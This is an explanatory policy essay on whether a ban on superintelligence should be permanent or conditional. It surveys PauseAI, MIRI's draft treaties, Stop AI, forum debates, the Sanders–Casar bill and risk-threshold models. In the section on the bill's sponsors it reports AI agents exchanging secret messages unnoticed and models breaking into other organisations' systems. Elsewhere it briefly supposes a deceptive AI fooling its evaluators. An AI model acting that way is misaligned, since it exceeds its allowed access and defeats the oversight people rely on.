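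Writing for PauseAI in 2026, da Rui and Fournes describe the pause as "an instrument, not our end goal" in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged, and they chose a pause partly because a mass movement needs one clear demand. At a Pause AI UK march in London, one protester similarly wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until people can do it safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

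MIRI's governance team compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and concluded that only one avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe (*Summary*, 2026). In that one, governments would first build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and would then probably use it to halt frontier AI for a long time.

The team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would last until AI development was "no longer catastrophically dangerous". The team leaves the exact test open but suggests that it might include:

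- an alignment research field that has been solving alignment problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution.

Governments could add conditions about unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems. The team wants governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and because they could end a long halt early.

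Researchers might struggle to meet the first of these conditions during the halt. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Researchers could still study existing models, but they could not train the more capable ones on which alignment methods seem most likely to fail. The monitored project might train those models, but governments would have to allow some dangerous work before they could be sure the methods were good enough.

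The book's website has a second, stricter draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It prohibits superintelligence "by any means" and has no end date. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", but no article lists conditions that would end the ban. The parties would review the treaty every three years, and any one of them could veto an amendment to the main text. A majority of the 15-member Executive Council could change the limits on training, but not the ban on superintelligence. A country could withdraw after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

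Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban should not last forever, but the treaty they propose can end only through amendment or withdrawal. They may not see this as a contradiction. According to the treaty's annotations, treaties of unlimited duration sometimes end anyway, as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did after the United States withdrew in 2019. But if researchers solved alignment and one government still vetoed an amendment, the ban would stay in force.

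### Does a safe project need a ban first?

Connor Leahy is US director of the campaign group ControlAI and led the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026, according to Modern CTO's *Episode 960*. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, he and Alfour want governments to prohibit superintelligence. They oppose a US ban on new data centres because people could still build dangerous AI under it.

In *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (April 2026), Leahy addresses people who hope to build a safe superintelligence before someone else builds an unsafe one. He assumes for the sake of argument that they have a research plan that would work. To carry it out, they would have to learn a great deal about how to build intelligence. He argues that they would learn how to build an unsafe superintelligence first, because it is much easier to build than a controlled one and lies on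 the same technical path. Someone might then build it by accident, a team member might leave and build it, or a stranger might build it after reading their papers.

One commenter lists three ways to avoid this: absolute secrecy and control, a line of research with no technical overlap with unsafe AI, or a global ban. Leahy concludes that a strongly enforced ban must be in place before anyone considers starting a safe project. He also thinks that anyone who tries to build superintelligence alone is openly threatening the world with violent conquest.

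Commenters disputed different steps of the argument. One argued that developers cannot leave out control, because they cannot get an AI to do anything useful without it. For example, GPT-3.5 was far more useful than GPT-3 without being far more intelligent, because OpenAI had used human feedback to direct it towards people's goals. This is a fair description of chatbots, whose makers can see when they misbehave and correct them, but it is weaker evidence about a system that could hide its failures.

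Another commenter, who works at a frontier AI company, thought the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence as long as safe ones had the vast majority of the computing power. Others replied that the unsafe system might be the company's own, running undetected on its servers with plenty of computing power. They also argued that attack can require far fewer resources than defence, since even a poorly resourced system might help someone obtain and release smallpox.

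A third commenter accepted the need for a ban and saw it as a way to delay superintelligence until building a safe one was about as easy as building an unsafe one. Someone objected that nobody can know how far away that point is, and that everyone might die if developers wrongly thought they had reached it.

Leahy's argument doesn't imply that the ban should be permanent, although he regards even attempting to build a safe superintelligence now as deeply immoral. He mentions MAGIC, a proposal for a single international organisation with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. Under such a scheme, the ban would still bind everyone else after the organisation began work on superintelligence, at least until the organisation succeeded.

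### Stop AI's reasons

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI. They shared an interest in civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow, according to Morgan. In September 2025 Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's headquarters and fasted for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. The company did not respond.

The two groups also disagree about permanence. PauseAI thinks alignment may be unsolvable, while Stop AI is certain that no experiment could ever show that a superintelligence will stay safe forever. Stop AI argues that it makes no sense to seek benefits from superintelligence, such as curing cancer or fixing climate change, without proof of safety. Since it thinks such proof is impossible, it concludes that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

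No technology could pass that test, because no finite experiment can show that something will be safe forever. Stop AI can reasonably demand much stronger evidence about a machine that might kill everyone than about a new drug. But the lack of proof alone will not persuade people who accept a small risk in return for large benefits.

Stop AI gives several other reasons for a permanent ban, and most of them would survive a solution to alignment.

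| Stop AI's reason | If researchers solved alignment | What else might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | Mostly answered | – |
| AI could permanently destroy democracy | Remains, because an obedient AI could serve a dictator | Limits on who controls it |
| AI would take most jobs | Remains, and reliable AI might replace more workers | Sharing the income that AI produces |
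| People would lose the purpose they find in work | Remains | Perhaps other sources of purpose |
| Human thought should always be "at the forefront of intelligence" | Remains | Nothing, since superintelligence is by definition more capable |

Only the last of these reasons rules out superintelligence under all conditions. Better institutions might protect democracy and people's incomes, but someone who doubts such institutions will ever exist may still want a permanent ban.

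Some of Stop AI's other demands have little to do with extinction. The group would ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video and destroy what already exists. It would also let members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work to save their jobs. But extinction seems to be its main concern. When asked whether it wants to ban all AI, the group says it wants to ban "whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive". The only danger mentioned in the message pinned to the top of its social media feed in January 2026 was the end of all human life.

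### Could humanity do without superintelligence for good?

A writer who signs as H.F. made a calmer case for never building smarter-than-human AI on the effective altruism movement's forum. H.F. asked why people could not accept the human condition as it was before anyone took such AI seriously, and described a world in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years. In that world, nobody develops AGI, AI tools for particular tasks hardly improve, and medicine lengthens life only modestly. Everyone grows up, ages and dies within about a century.

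H.F. argued that the surest way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent it. Setting aside whether a ban was practical, H.F. asked whether a future without AI would be acceptable. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had talked to thought it would not be. H.F. noted that even Yudkowsky, whom H.F. called perhaps the best-known AI abolitionist outside the movement, would not say that AGI should never exist.

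One commenter cited estimates of how valuable the future could be and replied that, if a world with more good lives is better, humanity might give up an enormous amount by staying on one planet with roughly its present technology. The commenter thought this could hold even for people who care only about those who will exist whatever we choose, because there could be a great many of them too. This reply is persuasive only to someone who counts possible future lives in this way, and H.F. addresses much of the appeal to people who feel that an ordinary human life lacks nothing. In January 2024 H.F. added a note saying that the discussion had changed their mind about what was realistic. They no longer thought that anyone could stall technological progress permanently, and they had begun to doubt that even a long pause was feasible. They did not withdraw the claim that such a future would be acceptable.

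A post on the same forum distinguished a long-term moratorium from attempts to slow AI down. One commenter thought that a moratorium could do a lot of good even if it lasted for decades, "but only if we eventually lift it". The commenter argued that keeping it indefinitely would require either stopping scientific and technological progress in general, or letting it continue and watching every person and computer ever more closely as AGI became easier to build. The commenter considered both an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

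The other participant was unsure how long a moratorium could last but leaned increasingly towards a very long one. They thought a moratorium could hold as long as enforcement methods improved faster than methods of building superintelligence, which would mean drastically slowing only some areas of science. They also thought that a world with slower progress could still flourish, and that people might develop much of the same technology without superintelligence if they had enough time. The participant suspected that those who insist on exploring every possible technology value progress for its own sake.

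Both participants would support a ban for the next few decades. They disagree about what a good future needs, and evidence about AI safety would not settle that. The first commenter asked to hear from anyone who believed that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The other participant said only that timescales "well beyond decades" would be very desirable if feasible, which is not quite the same position.

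### Can any ban be permanent?

Some safety researchers hesitate to sign a call for a ban because they do not want it to last forever. The forum writer Ishual and a co-author heard this objection while privately circulating a one-sentence statement in favour of banning superintelligence. They answered it in a list of replies to people who agreed with the statement but would not sign it.

They replied that no ban is truly permanent, because politicians cannot make one impossible to overturn. Their statement doesn't mention permanence. They wanted a ban at least as hard to reverse as those on human cloning and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. To complaints that the statement had no mechanism for lifting the ban, they answered that every ban has one by default. They argued that if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, somebody would campaign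 to repeal the ban and win. If scientists never became confident enough, that would be a further reason to have the ban.

This is true of law in general, but a conditional prohibition differs in practice. If the text contains no test for lifting the ban, supporters of superintelligence have to win a political fight even after scientists agree that it is safe, while their opponents need only prevent a vote. The writers admit that a ban might outlast its justification, and cite nuclear power and medicines regulation as examples. They suggest that people who worry about delay sign anyway and then argue for the kind of ban they prefer.

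Some people do want a permanent ban. One commenter saw a political advantage in leaving the duration vague, because a phrase such as "some form of global ban or pause" lets these people sign alongside those who want a temporary ban. The same commenter pointed out that many people consider even a temporary ban impossible, so calling a permanent one unrealistic is a weak argument against working with its supporters.

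### Tegmark's two camps

In 2025 Max Tegmark wrote that people who say they belong to the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members usually argue that someone will build superintelligence anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should be first. Camp B opposes the race because superintelligence might be uncontrollable or lead to tyranny or extinction.

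Tegmark said people in both camps, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The camps split over the 2025 Statement, which Tegmark offered to the heads of all the US frontier AI companies. None of them signed it. He also thought Camp A tended to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tended to prefer binding safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

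Several readers objected that the division left them out. One was annoyed that Tegmark did not seem to understand their position, which was to try hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case coordination failed, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Another would gladly have signed a prohibition that depended on scientific consensus, but rejected the condition of public support because they thought many good policies had begun without it. A third worried that naming the camps would make people take sides and discourage more careful views. Someone else defended Tegmark, arguing that blurring the difference was dangerous because one camp's plan would kill everyone and the other's would not.

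The company heads have since become harder to assign to a camp. Amodei still intends to build more powerful AI and rejects a pause, as Camp A would, but he now wants binding laws that would let regulators block a dangerous model.

Tegmark's division also doesn't distinguish people who would lift a ban under some conditions from people who never would, because both belong in Camp B. Tegmark would lift it once developers can meet agreed safety standards, though he says it is controversial whether they ever will. Stop AI would keep the ban even if developers met those standards.

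### Unsafe for now, or undesirable even if safe

Whether a ban has to be permanent depends on the reason for it. Yudkowsky, Soares and PauseAI want a ban because nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. If researchers found out how, that reason would disappear, and keeping the ban would give up the benefits of superintelligence without making anyone safer. Thezvi's standard is that the risk has to become very low but need not reach zero.

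A conditional ban on advanced AI would last indefinitely if researchers never found out how to make the technology safe, so nobody would need to make it permanent in law. It would also let people correct their mistake if they had wrongly decided that safety was impossible.

The best safety argument for leaving out a condition for lifting the ban is that whoever applied it might wrongly decide it had been met. Officials might give in to pressure from companies, or a deceptive AI might fool the scientists. Stop AI presumably has a similar worry when it insists that the agency's staff must believe control is impossible. But a government willing to misjudge a safety test could also repeal a permanent ban, so leaving out the condition makes a bad decision harder but doesn't prevent it.

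No discovery about alignment could change the mind of someone who opposes even safe superintelligence because they believe that human thought should always lead, or that an ordinary human life is enough. For them, a ban that ended when scientists declared superintelligence safe would end just when somebody became likely to build it. Only this kind of objection requires a permanent ban. It also conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, in which smarter humans would eventually build superintelligence.

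Supporters of a ban can put off this disagreement as long as nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, Yudkowsky and Soares welcome allies with any view on AI art, self-driving cars or AI in schools, provided they want to prevent a rogue superintelligence. PauseAI and ControlAI have already signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A union or a church may well object to superintelligence even if it were proved safe.

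People who do not want even a safe superintelligence would get some of what they want from a ban that could be lifted only with public consent. In *Pause World*, Elmore hopes that during a pause the question would change from how much people can build to how much they should, with democratic oversight of the answer. Under PauseAI's proposal or the 2025 Statement, people opposed to even a safe superintelligence could help keep the ban in place, but it could end over their objections if most people came to want one.

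## How did a bill with both a permanent ban and a pause divide experts?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has safety rules in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Anyone who accepted only one of the two measures had to decide whether to support the whole bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, could accept a pause of several years but opposed the bill because of its permanent ban. An engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, although his statement favoured a ban "for the foreseeable future" rather than forever.

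### What the bill would do

According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar later narrowed their definition of it. Their 3 September summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

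The change in definition could decide whether existing models are legal. An AI that only equalled people would have been superintelligence under the first definition but not the second. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Greg Brockman said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A system could meet this test without surpassing people in most domains.

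The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), reports that the bill lists six of these. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had even one, including for use inside a company. According to Schlangen and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the list includes the capacity to:

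- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

| Measure | What it covers | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | AI that exceeds people across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Repeal |
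| Ban on precursor characteristics | Any system with a listed characteristic | Repeal, though a company could remove the characteristic from its system |
| Pause on advanced AI | Development of the most advanced systems below superintelligence | A working federal department with safety rules and a process for reviewing models |

The pause resembles what Scott Alexander calls a Regulatory Pause, because it would end when an institution was ready, whether or not researchers had solved alignment. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before releasing it. Casar told reporters that the pause would not cover all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

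The ban on precursor characteristics makes the pause less temporary than it appears. The sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. New safety rules would end the pause but presumably not this ban, so companies would have to remove those abilities before they could continue with such models. Almost any capable chatbot can also deceive someone if a user asks it to, so the ban's reach would depend heavily on how strictly the department interpreted "capacity".

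People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and loss of charter. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer might therefore commit a crime by knowingly ignoring a serious risk that a training run would produce a banned ability. That risk is hard to judge in advance, since even OpenAI's chief scientist does not know what abilities the company's next models will have.

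The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The American ban and pause would not depend on other countries agreeing.

### The sponsors' reasons

Sanders and Casar mostly argue that companies are losing control of their models. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company took nearly two weeks to find out. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems.

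Sanders's office wants to hold the companies to their own promises. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development". Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023 but dropped it in February 2026. These promises are a good argument for the pause but a weaker one for the permanent ban, because the companies promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards.

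The sponsors' argument about control also supports a narrower ban than the one they wrote. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI that goes beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off". Common Dreams reported that on 30 November he responded to Amodei's outline for legislation by again calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". The bill would prohibit even an AI that surpassed people at everything but still obeyed them, though such an AI would not fit Casar's description.

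Sanders gave a better reason for a permanent ban in an October column for *The Atlantic*. According to Inshe TV's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), he objected that some of the richest people in technology are willing to see machines replace humanity. He cited Altman's 2017 prediction that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants, and Musk's comparison of people to the small program that starts a computer. Sanders sided with Pope Leo XIV, who wrote in his first encyclical that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed. Solving alignment would not answer this objection, because even an obedient superintelligence would surpass people.

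The same report says Sanders wants to ban superintelligence until a federal body guarantees it is safe. This may be a loose summary, because the bill's ban on superintelligence has no such condition.

### Marcus's objection and Aguirre's alternative

Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the proposal on the day it was announced, before the sponsors narrowed their definition. He asked the US Senate for an AI agency in 2023 and still wants one. He thinks the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting "a number of years", until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment. But he rejects "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" because he thinks it is too broad and would certainly leave the United States behind.

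He also thinks the sponsors are naive about how hard it is to measure an AI's abilities, and fears that authoritarians could exploit the rules. He believes the proposal focuses too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on present ones.

Marcus suggests that Sanders and Casar borrow wording from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would let companies keep developing narrow tools, as well as systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Companies could build systems with "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient.

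This is a conditional prohibition. It resembles the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, except that an authority would judge the evidence, with no need for scientific consensus or public consent. It would also apply to systems well short of superintelligence. Aguirre's wording and the bill would both require official approval for many systems between today's frontier and superintelligence. But Aguirre would let a developer build superintelligence, or an AI that automates AI research, if the evidence were good enough.

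Marcus likes this wording because it sets a high standard and so gives companies an incentive to meet it. However, nothing in the passage he quotes is about other countries, so his objection to acting alone still applies. If only the United States adopted this wording and no American company could pass the test for ten years, China would have the same ten years to catch up as under a ban. A unilateral pause of several years would also give China time to catch up.

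Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that regulators can judge models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They were criticising Amodei's proposals and feared that companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their argument also applies to the authority Aguirre proposes and to the approvals the Sanders–Casar department would grant after the pause. Aguirre's demand for high assurance partly answers this, because an authority that could not tell whether a model was safe would have to refuse it. The authority would also need enough independence to keep refusing.

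### Who supported the bill?

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". He thought a ban on developing superintelligence would be "a positive change for the foreseeable future".

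Neither statement gives a reason to prohibit superintelligence forever. Cerón Uribe objects to a gamble that could also go extremely well, so he might change his mind if the odds were much better. Scholz could support this bill now and its repeal in thirty years without contradiction.

Endorsements of a bill show people's views only imprecisely. *A superintelligence bill was just introduced*, a post on an AI safety forum, urged researchers to publicly support the bill's principle while also stating their reservations. It warned that if experts only criticized the bill, politicians would have little reason to pursue the subject. Someone who followed this advice might endorse the bill despite disliking its permanent ban.

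The post also called support for the bill a "tangible manifestation" of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. That overstates the connection, since many of the letter's signatories oppose a pause.

On 16 September Sanders held a briefing on AI for his fellow senators. The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development*. Agreeing to warn senators about AI doesn't mean they endorsed the bill. Hinton signed the 2025 Statement and Tegmark's institute published it, but the prohibition it called for could be lifted, unlike the bill's permanent ban.

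Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Marcus would keep the pause and drop the permanent ban. The OpenAI employee who in 2025 rejected a general pause but welcomed a ban on dangerous superintelligence would presumably prefer the reverse.

### Objections to acting alone

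Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. His reply is a reason to prefer laws to voluntary commitments, but it does not explain why the United States should stop before China does.

Sanders told the Associated Press that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China. He pointed out that Ronald Reagan, a staunch conservative, had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But that treaty limited both countries, whereas the bill would bind American developers first. Its supporters could argue that the United States would be more convincing in negotiations if it had already stopped, and that export controls would slow its rivals in the meantime. The risk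 is that China would continue developing advanced AI anyway.

### Objections to the definitions

Schlangen argues that the bill would punish developers for what their systems could do rather than for harm they have done. It would, but laws against building nuclear weapons also punish people before any harm occurs, and nobody could enforce a law after human extinction.

His objection to the wording is harder to answer. Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, but the term appears only once in the text, without a definition. The bill instead prohibits AI that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research and development, so the prohibition could apply to the company's existing models. The sponsors may want this, but someone who had heard only about a ban on superintelligence would not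 expect it.

Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) claims that the definition of superintelligence could cover the software in ordinary computers and smartphones. This is an exaggeration, since a calculator beats people at arithmetic but not across a broad range of cognitive tasks.

According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has a general reply to such complaints: many laws regulate categories whose boundaries experts have to interpret, and by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a good argument for letting a regulator interpret the line and update its guidance, but it is less reassuring to an engineer who could go to prison for misjudging that line.

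### Objections to any stop, and to the regulator

Townhall opposes both halves of the bill. It argues that company heads exaggerate the dangers of AI as marketing, that today's systems are narrow tools, and that machines with desires of their own are decades away. It calls these systems "massively complex 'if-then' trees", which is wrong, because developers train neural networks rather than writing out their rules. The marketing theory also does little to explain the break-in at Hugging Face, which was a real attack on another company. If superintelligence were decades away, a ban on it would restrict little for now, so this objection applies mainly to the pause and the ban on precursor characteristics.

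Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could threaten freedom and security but opposes letting a federal department decide which systems may proceed. It cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025 as a reason to doubt Washington's competence, but acknowledges that such comparisons do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Its greater concern is that the department would become politicised.

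This concern applies at least as much to Aguirre's proposal, because the authority he proposes would decide whether each developer had provided enough evidence. A flat ban on superintelligence would leave officials less to decide, although they would still have to say which systems it covered. Someone who distrusts the government might therefore find a permanent ban easier to accept than a conditional one.

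### What "permanent" would mean for developers

Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, though Marcus complains that only an act of Congress could undo this one. "Permanent" therefore means that superintelligence stays illegal unless politicians act, however much the evidence changes.

Under Aguirre's wording, a company that had solved alignment would take its evidence to the authority, but under the bill it would have to persuade Congress to change the law, which normally takes a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Suppose a company thinks it has a 30% chance of demonstrating within ten years that it can build superintelligence safely. If a fair authority judges the evidence, the company also has a 30% chance of being allowed to build it. If Congress would repeal the ban after only one in three such demonstrations, that chance falls to 10%, and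 the safety research is worth about a third as much to the company.

The bill would still reward safety research on less capable systems, because companies would need the department's approval to release them. But it would remove the incentive to make superintelligence safe, which Marcus wants to preserve.

People who fear a race might see the ban's permanence as an advantage. A company that expected eventual approval would have reason to keep its researchers and chips ready, and to press the authority to interpret the evidence leniently. If superintelligence could never be sold legally, investors would be less willing to fund such preparations, and the company might turn to narrower products, such as tools for medical research.

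### Where the bill stands

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law. It was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the congressional term ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

They had said it should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won back Congress in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams. Democrats did well in those elections, but President Trump can veto legislation until January 2029 and has said he will not "stifle growth" in AI. His voters may be more open to the idea. In a September poll, 63% of Republicans supported combining a pause with a permanent ban, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

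In November Casar began promoting a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that recursive self-improvement should not continue unabated "until we have better control on the situation". A bill with that wording would prohibit it conditionally, which is closer to what Marcus wants than the permanent ban Casar proposed in September. Casar would still have to define recursive self-improvement and say who would decide that people had enough control.

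## How much risk would justify giving up superintelligence for good?

The acceptable risk of catastrophe depends on how much better superintelligence would make the world if it went well, and people disagree about that at least as much as about the danger. Someone who thinks it would make the world 10% better should want to give it up forever if the risk can never fall below about 9%, while someone who thinks it would make the world ten times better should accept any risk up to 90%.

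### The break-even risk

Suppose that a world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence is worth 1. If people build it and all goes well, the world is worth G, and if a catastrophe kills everyone, it is worth 0. Let r be the irreducible risk, the chance of catastrophe that would remain however long people prepared. Building superintelligence eventually has an expected value of (1 − r) × G, so it beats never building when

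(1 − r) × G > 1, which is the same as r < 1 − 1/G.

A permanent ban is better only if r is above 1 − 1/G.

| Value of a good outcome (G) | Calculation | A permanent ban is better if the irreducible risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 − 1/1.1 | about 9% |
| 2 | 1 − 1/2 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 − 1/10 | 90% |

If G is 2 and r is 50%, building superintelligence is a coin flip between a world worth 2 and a world worth nothing. The average is 1, the same as never building it. Nobody can measure the worth of a world directly, but people can ask themselves which gambles they would take. Anyone who would refuse this coin flip has a G below 2, no matter how good they expect the future to be.

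### Present risk and irreducible risk

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A person can agree with him and still reject a permanent ban, because he is estimating the risk on the present course of AI development, while r is the risk that would remain even if people did the best they ever could.

Suppose a person thinks G is 1.1 and the risk of building superintelligence now is 15%. Building now is worth 0.85 × 1.1, or about 0.94, so never building would be better. If decades of alignment research could cut the risk to 2%, building then would be worth about 1.08, minus whatever was lost by waiting. This person should oppose both building superintelligence now and banning it forever. They should want a permanent ban only if they expect research to stall with the risk still above 9%.

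A person with a higher G might reject a permanent ban even if research achieved nothing. If G is 10, building now at a risk of 15% is worth 8.5, far more than never building, though waiting until the risk is lower might be better still.

Stop AI argues that no experiment could show that a superintelligence will stay safe. If the group is right, the risk r is above zero, but justifying a permanent ban requires the much stronger claim that r is above the threshold.

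On the other hand, r has to cover every superintelligence anyone ever builds, including the first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue, and sets his own at 2%. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) warns in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

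### Longer lives

Hopes for medicine raise G the most. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live another 40 years on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country is now. At the death rate of those 20-year-olds, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

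G is then 1,400/40, or 35, and the threshold is 97%. Bostrom compares launching immediately with never launching, so on these assumptions even a 95% chance that everyone dies at once would be worth taking. He rejects the common analogy with Russian roulette and prefers to compare superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die if medicine does not improve.

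The 97% threshold is sensitive to its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. It also falls if people care less about years in the distant future. Applying the 3% annual discount rate that Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper reduces G from 35 to about 1.8 and the threshold to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much.

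People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He allows for this with a mild adjustment from health economics, which would lower the 97% only to about 93%. On the strongest version of the idea, which he calls the "full cup" view, life beyond about 70 adds little, so longer lives would hardly raise G.

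Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk the next ten years for another thousand.

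### Jones's model of growth and risk

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much existential risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth and, later in the paper, for longer lives. In his first model, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption per person by a fraction g and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it, so as to maximise

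e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years. The second is people's well-being, u, at the level of consumption they would have reached by then, starting from c₀ today. Death counts as 0.

Jones sets g at 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If δ is 1%, running the AI for another year costs 1% of that value, or 6% of a year's consumption, and brings a gain of 10%, so society should run it. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more compared with consumption, and society should stop when the ratio reaches g/δ, which is 10 when δ is 1%. If δ is 2%, the first year's cost of 12% exceeds the 10% gain, so society should never start.

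How soon society reaches the stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often represent this with a number, γ, in the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1.

Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being when γ is 1, but when γ is 2 or more, well-being cannot exceed a ceiling, ū, however much people consume.

With a δ of 1% and a γ of 1, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction would be 33%. With a γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4%. Jones says his values for δ are "completely made up".

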